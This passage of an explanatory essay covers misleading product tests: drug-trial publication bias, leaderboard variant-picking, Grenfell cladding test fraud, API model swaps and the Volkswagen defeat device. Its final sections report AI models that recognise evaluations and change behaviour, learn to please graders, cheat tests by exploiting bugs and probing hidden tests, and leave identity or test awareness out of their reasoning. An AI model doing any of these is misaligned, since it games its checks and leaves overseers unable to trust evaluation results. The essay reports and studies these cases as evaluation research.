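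They found no commercially sensitive information in the lightly redacted reports they got from the EMA. Roche and its competitors may be better judges of that, but a company that claims trade secrecy should be able to say which pages would help a competitor and how. Roche never gave those details.

Companies also worry that hostile researchers will search a large dataset until they find something alarming. That is also selective reporting, and the remedy is the same. Researchers publish their analysis plan before analyzing the data, as the Cochrane team did.

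### Registration and whether companies comply

A sponsor enters a trial, its design and its primary outcome in a public trial register before the results exist. Anyone can then notice if no report appears or if the report features a different outcome.

The US register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73 per cent over five months in 2005. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for results to be made public.

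*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2008 comparison for four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 others, or 47 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs. The inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and to about zero in an analysis restricted to clearly approved doses. But one of the four drugs, vilazodone, still had five negative trials that no journal had published.

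The improvement may not be due to registration alone, since lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants were also putting pressure on companies. Enforcement was weak. Turner and colleagues report that uncollected fines under the 2007 law had exceeded $5 billion, and that many journals that officially required registration still published unregistered trials. They would prefer journals to decide whether to publish a study before it begins, based on its question and methods, in a format called Registered Reports. More than 300 journals offered this format by late 2021, but few of the major medical journals did.

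Register entries also leave out much of what a reader needs to evaluate a trial. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a check for 12 such details, including how patients were randomised. Clinical study reports gave complete information on 90 per cent of these details, register entries on 51 per cent and journal articles on 46 per cent. The EMA began publishing study reports for new drugs in 2016, but suspended this for most products from 2018 to 2023, after Brexit forced it to leave London.

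### The best of 27

AI developers can produce a new version of a model far more cheaply than a drug company can run another trial, so they have many more results to choose from. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants of a model on a benchmark of 400 questions, and each variant would answer 70 per cent correctly in the long run. Each variant's score has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 400), or about 2.3 percentage points.

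If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that all 27 scores fall below a level *x* standard deviations above the average is Φ(*x*)²⁷, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single score does. Setting this to one half gives Φ(*x*) ≈ 0.975, so the median best score is about 1.95 standard deviations above the average. The mean best score is slightly higher, at 2.0 standard deviations, because occasional very lucky runs pull it up. The developer can therefore expect to announce a score of about 74.6 per cent for a model whose true level is 70.

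The expected gain is 0.56 standard deviations for the best of two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty, so most of the benefit comes from the first few attempts. The gain is smaller when all variants face the same questions, since an easy set raises every score together. If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, and that part is about half when the true differences are as large as the noise. Retesting on new questions removes the part of the lead due to luck and keeps the real part.

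### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena (now known as Arena), ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased model variants at once on Chatbot Arena without having to publish the scores. The researchers counted 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They could not see the private variants' final scores, so their count shows how many variants Meta could choose from, but not how much it gained by choosing.

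To measure the effect of luck, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other developers ranked between them.

LMArena correctly points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the uncertainty ranges of those two scores overlap. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this kind of noise. LMArena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objects that such figures depend on a spread the researchers chose. Its own calculation gives a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants after 3,000 votes.

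By the arithmetic above, LMArena's figure implies noise of about 5 points per score and a gain of about 10 points from 27 variants. The two identical copies had ranges of about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95 per cent ranges, they imply twice as much noise and a gain of about 20 points. Both gains are far below 100 points, though 17 points were enough to move a model past four others.

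LMArena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test multiple variants and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began labelling scores "preliminary" for models it had tested anonymously, until enough new votes came in after release. New votes reduce the effect of luck on a score, but slowly if the early votes still count. If 3,000 early votes and 2,000 new ones were averaged together, three fifths of the gain from luck would remain.

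### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems made by the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25 per cent on it, when other models scored less than 2 per cent (Fortune, 2025). The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known either.

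Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 commissioned problems and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post that made the contributors' complaint public, Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, which outsiders cannot verify. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would receive even the held-out problems, without their solutions, so it would not be tested on questions that were new to everyone there.

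Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42 per cent of those whose solutions Epoch AI had held back. On the hardest tier, it solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of those OpenAI had not received. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is some evidence against gross cheating, but the main held-out set has only 53 problems, so the result is also compatible with a true advantage of more than 20 points on the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

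In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Restricted access had also given outside mathematicians little chance to find these errors, since Epoch AI could not share the commissioned problems without OpenAI's written permission.

### What system cards leave out

Most tests of AI models take place inside the company that develops them, and the public learns about the tests from the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. Developers sometimes release a model without one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in 2026, examined 30 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and found no published results from internal safety tests for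 25 of them.

When developers publish results, readers often cannot tell what would have counted as a bad result. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results meant that a model lacked dangerous capabilities, even though the models often seemed to perform well on the tests. Drug trial sponsors avoid this problem by naming the trial's primary outcome and threshold for success beforehand.

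AI has no general equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov. A hospital trial of a medical AI product can go on that register, but developers of general-purpose models do not have to list benchmark runs or safety tests publicly beforehand. Arena comes close to providing an equivalent for models already on the market. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score. For unreleased models, developers may still test several variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of variants, suggesting three at a time.

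A register need not publish the test questions, since doing so would let developers train on them. It could list the number of variants, the planned measure and every score, and a developer could commit to the questions cryptographically in advance. Finding unregistered tests is harder. A drug trial involves hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients, who all know it took place. An AI company can run a safety test overnight on its own computers and delete the result, and only its own staff could report the omission.

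## When the tested product is not the product sold

A company can publish all its test results and still mislead buyers if the product it tested differs from the one it sells. A test result supports a claim about a product only if the item tested matches the item in use in every respect that affects the result (the identity condition).

No two items are identical, so the tested product and the product sold need to match only in the ways that affect the result. The blood analyser's accuracy figures still hold if its maker changes the colour of the casing, but they may not if the maker buys the enzyme in the test strips from a new supplier, even if the recipe looks almost the same. Installation can matter as much as the parts, since an analyser that reads correctly on a bench may drift when a hospital mounts it above a radiator. The size of a software change is a particularly poor guide to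 its effect. Altering one number in the formula that turns an electrical signal into a glucose reading changes every result, while adding ten thousand lines of code for the menus may change none.

Often the only way to find out whether a difference matters is to test again. The maker chose the change and knows most about it, so it is reasonable to expect the maker to show that the old result still applies.

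### Folded panels at Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire in a flat spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block in London, and killed 72 people. Builders had recently covered the tower with insulation and aluminium panels. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), the panels were the main reason the flames spread so fast.

The French company Arconic made the panels from 3 mm of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium. It sold them flat, and a fabricator could cut them to size for riveting or fold the edges into a shallow tray, called a cassette, that hangs on hidden rails. In December 2004 the French laboratory CSTB tested both forms. The riveted panels did well enough for European class B. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the fire was giving off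 more than 400 kilowatts of heat. Both forms used the same sheets, but folding exposes more of the plastic and creates ledges where it can collect as it melts.

Arconic's staff dismissed the cassette result as a fluke, did not repeat the test, and told customers that the product was class B in either form. To sell it in Britain, the company also needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a certifier that designers trusted. Its contract with the BBA required it to disclose all its test data, but it sent only the riveted result. The BBA's project manager did not ask for cassette data, although CSTB had written that the class applied only to the riveted form. The manager thought the fixing method was irrelevant because the BBA was assessing the panel as it left the factory, although the panel would never be installed in that form. The BBA's certificate of January 2008 covered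 both forms without distinguishing between them.

CSTB had to cut short further cassette tests in 2011 and 2013, and it rated the cassettes class E. Arconic did not tell the BBA. In February 2014 it told its sales staff that every version of the panel was now class E. Two months later, its British sales representative sent the old certificate to the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower.

Meanwhile, the BBA was trying to review that certificate. It wrote to Arconic at least twelve times without getting the information it needed. In January 2015 it completed the review from public sources, although it could have threatened to suspend the certificate. The reviewer had no training in fire performance. Staff also did not look for newer tests, because they believed that a product's fire class could not change unless the product did. But the laboratory's classifications expired after five years.

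Arconic argued that designers were responsible for checking that the panel suited their building, and that the certificate described only what the panel could achieve. The inquiry accepted the first argument "up to a point", but a designer cannot take account of a result that the maker hides. It concluded that Arconic had concealed the cassette result deliberately and dishonestly. Claude Wehrle, the employee most closely involved, declined to testify, citing a French law, so the inquiry relied on a written statement and company emails. In a 2010 email, Wehrle told colleagues to keep the cassettes' failure to reach class B "VERY CONFIDENTIAL".

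### Kingspan's new recipe

Most of the insulation on the tower came from Celotex, and about 5 per cent came from its competitor Kingspan. Both sold plastic foam that burns. Government guidance allowed such foam on buildings over 18 metres tall only as part of a wall design that had passed a large fire test. For this test, a laboratory builds a complete wall with its insulation and outer panels, lights a fire at the bottom and measures how the heat spreads up the wall. A pass applies only to that combination of parts.

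Kingspan passed a fire test in May 2005 with its K15 board behind cement-based panels that nobody would install on a real building. It then told customers that K15 itself was suitable for tall buildings. By September 2006 it was selling a different K15, which used a new gas mixture to expand the foam and had tiny holes in its foil facings. The holes covered less than 0.5 per cent of the surface. Kingspan's technical director did not consider them significant, although the foil's manufacturer had warned that gases could escape through them and burn. In small tests, the new foam caught fire sooner than the old foam and gave off about twice as much heat. The first large test of a wall containing it, in December 2007, produced what a Kingspan employee called a "raging inferno", and three more walls failed in 2008.

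Kingspan kept selling the new board on the basis of the 2005 test, and withdrew the old reports only in October 2020, after the inquiry had investigated them. The technical director called the reliance on old tests a mistake, but the inquiry found it deliberate. Kingspan's managers also said that other parts of the walls might have caused the failures. That is possible, but by the same reasoning, the cement-based panels may have contributed more to the 2005 pass than K15 did.

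### Celotex's extra boards

Celotex wanted a share of Kingspan's market. In November 2013 Jonathan Roper, who worked on the project, told a manager that "realistically our product shouldn't be used behind most cladding panels" because it would burn in a fire. Celotex went ahead, and in February 2014 it had a wall tested by BRE, which had also tested Kingspan's. Flames went over the top after 26 minutes, and the wall failed the test.

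The wall passed on a second attempt in May, after Celotex thickened the outer panels from 8 to 12 mm and added 6 mm boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn. It placed the boards at the top of the wall and over the upper temperature sensors, where a reading above 600°C could mean failure. It covered them with thinner outer panels to keep the surface as even as possible.

BRE's report described the wall without mentioning the magnesium oxide boards, though one photograph showed them. Celotex gave BRE a false reason for removing that photograph. BRE left it in, but the two colleagues who checked the report did not notice the discrepancy. Philip Clark, who ran the test for BRE, denied knowing about the boards. The inquiry did not believe him, because he had signed for the thinner panels and a head camera had recorded remarks that were hard to explain unless he knew. The inquiry also thought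 BRE had grown too close to its clients over the years.

Roper told the inquiry that a manager, Paul Evans, had asked for a version of the company's slides that left out the failed test and the magnesium oxide boards. Evans did not remember making the request. He said at first that the boards had come to light only in 2017, but eventually accepted that he had known of them by mid-May 2014.

Even an accurate report would not have covered Grenfell Tower, because the builders there put the insulation behind Arconic's polyethylene panels.

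### Remedies and their limits

The tester can choose the samples, by taking them from the warehouse or buying them in a shop. This prevents a maker from sending in a specially made item, and repeated sampling can catch a later change of materials, such as the French company PIP's switch to cheap silicone in its breast implants. But sampling would not have exposed Celotex, whose trick involved the rest of the test wall, or Arconic, whose sheets were the same in both tests.

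In those cases, someone has to record the whole test set-up and compare it with real use. BRE's procedures already required staff to check the wall against its drawings, but Celotex never had new drawings made for the May test, and Clark said that staff did not normally use the checklists. The photographs did show the extra boards, and the inquiry thought a careful reader who compared two of the photographs would have noticed something odd. Few outsiders could make that comparison, because Celotex did not generally release its test reports. Kingspan was also reluctant to show customers its 2005 report.

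Publishing full reports would help only if they included the failed tests. Arconic ignored its contractual duty to disclose failures. The BBA had asked CSTB to report serious problems in Arconic's production, but never asked it for test results. If laboratories sent every result straight to the certifier, a maker could not pass on only the good ones, though it could still hide failures by using a laboratory the certifier did not know about.

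Retesting a product after a change addresses cases like Kingspan's, as long as someone outside the company learns of the change. Kingspan's own development procedure required fire testing, but a manager signed off that stage in February 2008, when the testing was still unfinished and the new board had been on sale for more than a year.

### What Britain has changed

In 2018 the government banned most combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall in England. Makers can no longer use a large wall test to justify combustible insulation on these buildings, so they have one less opportunity to claim that a result covers more than was tested.

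Reform of testing itself has been slower. Only about a third of construction products were regulated, according to *Government Publishes Construction Products Reform Proposals Following Grenfell* (2026), from the fire industry body FIA. The housing ministry's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (MHCLG, 2026), which was open for consultation until 20 May, proposed a general safety requirement for all of them. The national regulator would also license every British body that tests or certifies construction products, according to the law firm Beale & Co. Gowling WLG's *Construction Products Reform White Paper published* adds that makers would have to disclose their tests to certification schemes, and that the regulator could demand test information. Breaching the general safety requirement could bring an unlimited fine or up to two years in prison, according to Mills & Reeve's *Construction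 products regulatory reforms* (2026).

These powers would have let a regulator obtain Arconic's cassette results, though it would still have needed a reason to ask. Inside Housing's *Government unveils reforms of construction product regime* reported that, nearly nine years after the fire, the government said "too little has changed".

### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an AI model that anyone could download, and advertised a score that put it second on Chatbot Arena. Meta disclosed in the small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned for conversation and did not release. When LMArena added the downloadable model to the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd.

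Meta said that it experimented with many custom variants. It had disclosed, though not prominently, that the tested model differed from the released one. LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. Testing a different model from the one released is a separate problem from picking the best of 27 private variants. Even if Meta had tested only the experimental version, and only once, developers would have learned little from the score about the model they could use. The mismatch came to light quickly because outsiders could test the released model themselves.

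### Swapped models behind the same name

Most people use a model by sending text to a provider's computers through an interface called an API, so they cannot see which model answered. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could exploit this by charging for one model and running a cheaper one. The provider could also compress the model by storing each of its numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory but can change the answers. A swap is harder to detect if the provider makes it for only some requests, or runs the genuine model whenever it recognises a benchmark question.

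*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of well-known models. It identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models from each of three services. The main method compares a model's answers to specially designed questions with "fingerprints" of known models. For 11 of the 24 service-model pairs, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

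They also tried the method on six set-ups where they knew which model was running. It wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest set-ups and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. A second method, which statistically compares answers from the reseller and the official source, wrongly flagged about 5 per cent and missed about 19 per cent. At a 3 per cent false-alarm rate, 24 honest combinations would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 11. But two of the 11 matched a larger, more expensive model from the same family, which a reseller has little reason to supply, so the method may sometimes confuse closely related models.

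A correct fingerprint does not guarantee the same performance either. All three services passed the fingerprint check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model's accuracy on a set of medical questions was about 37 per cent through them, compared with 84 per cent through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model but had it reason less before answering, to save money. If so, Google's results would not apply to the resold versions, even though the underlying model was the same.

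### Catching a provider that cheats on one request in ten

Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, so a detector has to tolerate those differences without missing a swap. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed one that needs only the returned text and a copy of the claimed model. It works in four steps:

1. The auditor runs the copy over each answer and calculates how surprising each word (strictly, each word fragment) is, as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it.
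2. From each value the auditor subtracts the surprise the model would expect at that point. Adding up these differences over the answer and dividing by their standard deviation gives a score *z*. A genuine answer should score near 0.
3. Providers choose different "temperatures", a setting for how random the answers are, and this shifts all the scores together. The auditor finds the temperature that centres the whole batch on zero. Answers from a cheaper model mixed into the batch still stand out.
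4. The auditor counts the answers with *z* above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than honest settings would normally produce. In one set of tests, the limit was 5 answers out of 200.

Across 26 services that the researchers treated as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. When the researchers replaced one answer in ten with another model's, 200 requests were enough to detect the swaps at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges. The researchers also adjusted older methods, including a version of the statistical comparison that Zhang and colleagues used, to tolerate the same honest settings. The adjusted methods caught none of these partial swaps in the main short-answer tests.

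The method was worst at detecting a swap to the previous release of the same model. In one setting with long answers, it caught this at most 7 per cent of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older release. Heavy compression was also hard to detect. Services that stored the model's numbers in about four bits passed almost every time on short answers. On long answers, the method flagged such services for one model between 2 and 53 per cent of the time, and some of those services also differed in other settings.

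The method requires a copy of the model, so it does not work for models that developers keep private. An auditor can compare a reseller's service with the developer's official one, but that does not help if the developer has changed the official model. Some developers offer dated versions, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", so users at least know when a change is supposed to have happened. But outsiders still have to trust that the developer leaves a dated version unchanged, unless special hardware can prove which model is running.

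### The model and everything around it

An AI product usually contains more than a model. The provider adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, and often includes filters that block dangerous requests and tools such as web search. A refusal rate measured with the filters on does not apply to a copy of the model that someone downloads and runs without them. Testing the model without its tools can also make the product look safer than it is, because a model that cannot plan a cyberattack by itself might manage it with a web browser and a program for running code.

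Mei and colleagues audited a service that openly added its own system prompt to the model. Their detector flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. Those flags were presumably false alarms if read as evidence of a swapped model. But they correctly indicated that the service was not the same product as the model alone, since its users were getting noticeably different answers. A test report should therefore list the version, system prompt, tools, filters and amount of reasoning allowed as well as the model's name, so that a buyer can compare them with the product on sale.

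## Products that behave differently under test

A product can pass an honest test and then behave differently in use because something in it responds to the test. Comparing the tested item with the one in the shop won't reveal this, because the two are the same.

A product can come to behave differently under test in three ways. The maker may design it to, for instance by programming a blood analyser to detect the control fluid that inspectors use and then average ten readings instead of taking one. A system trained on feedback may learn to produce whatever its graders approve of, without anyone intending it. A capable system may also recognise a test from clues that nobody planted, and behave differently as a result. Deliberate design is fraud, but in the other two cases good results may mislead the developer as much as any outsider.

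### Volkswagen

Before a carmaker can sell a diesel car in the United States, the car has to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. In the laboratory test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a sequence of speeds. The sequence is public and never varies, which makes results comparable but also makes the test easy to recognise.

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software recognised when they were undergoing an emissions test. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015, the software detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the time since the engine started and the air pressure. The steering wheel position was useful because nobody steers a car that is being tested on rollers. Computer scientists who later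 extracted the software found that it also compared the distance covered since the start with the curves of known test cycles. If the drive matched a test, the emission controls worked fully. Otherwise the software switched to a "road calibration" that weakened them, which reduced wear on the exhaust filter in some cars and saved urea solution in others.

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, contracted West Virginia University to measure emissions from European-made diesel cars on American roads. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team checked three cars for faults, fitted them with portable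 measuring equipment and drove them over five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. The team also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, tested two of the cars in its own laboratory.

| Car | NOx on the five road routes | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | about half the limit |
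| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | about a third of the limit |
| C | within the limit, except about 10 times it in the hills | not tested |

The report did not name a manufacturer or accuse anyone, and it limited its conclusions to the three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that cars A and B were Volkswagens. Car C used the same kind of urea system as car B and met the limit on most routes, so road driving alone did not explain car B's high emissions. But car C exceeded the limit by a large margin in the hills, which shows that such a result on one route does not prove cheating.

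Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions were to blame, and in December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. The Air Resources Board tested updated cars the following May and found little improvement. The board's engineers then changed the laboratory test, repeating one part of the standard cycle. NOx rose during the run, although the exhaust system was hot enough to work. Volkswagen could not explain this, and the regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesel models until it did. On 3 September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed a "defeat device". About 11 million cars worldwide had the defeat software.

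When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it also admitted that employees had used software updates to make the cheat more precise by having it check the steering angle. The road measurements raised suspicion and the altered laboratory test narrowed down the cause, but the confession came only when regulators withheld something Volkswagen needed.

### Why road tests work, and what they cost

A product can switch to better behaviour for tests only if it can detect them. Unannounced tests give it no warning, varied tests give it no fixed pattern to detect, and measurement during ordinary use removes the difference between test and use. Software that must comply whenever a tester might be measuring has to comply almost all the time, which leaves little to gain from cheating.

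Road tests are less repeatable than laboratory tests. In the laboratory, car B emitted an average of 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, with a standard deviation of 0.002, or about 12 per cent of the average. On the long drive it averaged 0.26 grams, six times the limit, with a standard deviation of 0.21, or 81 per cent. If separate drives varied that much, a tester who wanted to estimate the average to within 20 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, would need about (1.96 × 0.81 ÷ 0.20)² ≈ 63 drives, compared with two laboratory runs. Some of the variation is informative, since the same car met the limit while cruising on flat road. But it also means that a road test may miss a car that exceeds the limit by 20 per cent, even though it would easily catch one emitting 20 times the limit.

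Manufacturers have used this weakness in their defence. After the West Virginia researchers tested two Fiat Chrysler diesel models on the road, the company objected to comparing the results with those from the EPA's laboratory procedures. Its statement, carried by Automotive Testing Technology International, also said that a law firm suing the company appeared to have commissioned the tests. Both points were fair, but neither showed that the cars were clean. In 2022 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiring to mislead regulators about its diesel emissions.

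### On-road testing in Europe

The European Union was already preparing road tests when the scandal broke. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, using data mostly from members of the working group drafting the new rules, and found average NOx emissions about seven times the European limit. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass a road test with portable equipment as well as the laboratory test. The road test lasts 90 to 120 minutes and includes city, country and motorway driving.

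Because road measurements are less exact, the EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. It later cut the multiple to 1.43, and in 2023 to 1.1 for new models. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars already on the market and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. Diesel cars approved under the road test emit far less NOx in real driving than those approved before it.

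The road test also has limits, including on temperature and altitude, and a maker can still design for them. The update that Volkswagen installed in Europe to remove its original cheat kept one emission control fully working only between 15 and 33°C. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this temperature limit was also a defeat device, and that a maker could not justify one that operated for most of the year.

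### AI models that recognise a test

An AI model has many more clues that it is being tested than the angle of a steering wheel. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes models that took a multiple-choice format as a sign of an evaluation, or noted that real users write less formally. The study it describes found a "substantial, though not yet superhuman" level of evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that one is being tested. The best model distinguished tests from real use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

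A model's awareness of being tested makes a test misleading only if it changes what the model does. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3, but that part of the fall probably came from greater awareness of being tested. The share of cases in which o3 mentioned a test rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent, which is too small a rise to explain most of the improvement unless o3 often recognised tests without mentioning them.

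Newer models appear more sensitive to being tested. When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it used readouts of the model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found that this had happened in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look better than it is.

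One small experiment suggests that an AI model might behave differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when told, in one added line, that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

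### OpenAI's experiment with test objectives

Volkswagen's software made its cars look cleaner than they were, but OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models working as agents on long tasks, in which the models had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

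The gaps seem to come from what the models assumed the tests were measuring. They were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. For example, an agent that encounters a locked file might bypass the lock if it assumes the test is about finishing the job, but stop if it assumes the test is about respecting limits.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the model. Telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a false one lowered it substantially. *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, an article from the consultancy SEIKOURI, identifies the model as GPT-6.1 Sol and puts the swing at 74 points. This swing is the effect of changing what the model was told, not the error in an ordinary test score. Still, two laboratories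 could get very different scores for the same model by describing the same task differently.

This may also explain peralice's result. The added line told Fable 5.2 that it was in a test and also that the test measured its behaviour, which comes close to stating the objective.

### Learning to please the grader

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The resulting model may do what its developer wants, or it may do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as a grader is present.

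To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward one coding style and the developer prefers another. The other learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the first style than the second copy does, so if they use it in 80 and 30 per cent of their programs, the gap is 50 points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the developer would have a negative gap.

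They applied this to snapshots from a training run of o3. The gap grew over the course of training, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. Whether the late snapshot admitted failure or covertly broke a rule to finish a task also depended far more on which it believed the grader rewarded. This dependence could have developed without anyone at OpenAI intending it. The snapshots had received no safety training, so a released model might depend less on its grader.

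Some models go further and cheat on the test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same set-up. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and tried to uncover hidden parts of the tests, so METR's measurement depended heavily on how it counted those attempts.

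### Models that respond to who is asking

A model may also react to the tester. Some AI tools give the model the user's email address, so an auditor who logs in with a work account may reveal who they are. Transluce, an independent non-profit laboratory, studied this effect in *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026). It gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities: 70 well-known AI figures, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans.

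On average, the effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. Its grades were 0.11 points lower out of ten, and it refused borderline requests about as often. The shifts with the invented colleagues were in the same direction but smaller.

A few individuals made a much bigger difference. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the same confidence measure fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. Picking the most extreme of 280 identities exaggerates the effect, just as picking the best of 27 model variants does, but the largest shift from chance alone would typically be only about three standard deviations. Claude was also 7 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came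 from Askell, and 14 points more likely when they came from Emily Bender, a linguist. Zhong and colleagues consider none of this obviously harmful, but it gives auditors a good reason to run at least some tests from ordinary accounts.

The shifts also left little trace in the written reasoning of the latest GPT and Claude models. In a comparison of 24 models, they mentioned the user's identity in less than 3 per cent of their reasoning, compared with 30 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64 per cent for GLM-4.6, but their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63 per cent, was an exception among newer models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research saw a similar decline in remarks about being tested from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without saying so. White-box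 methods can help distinguish these explanations. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's finding that damping one internal signal of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 moderately increased its misbehaviour.

### Sampling real use

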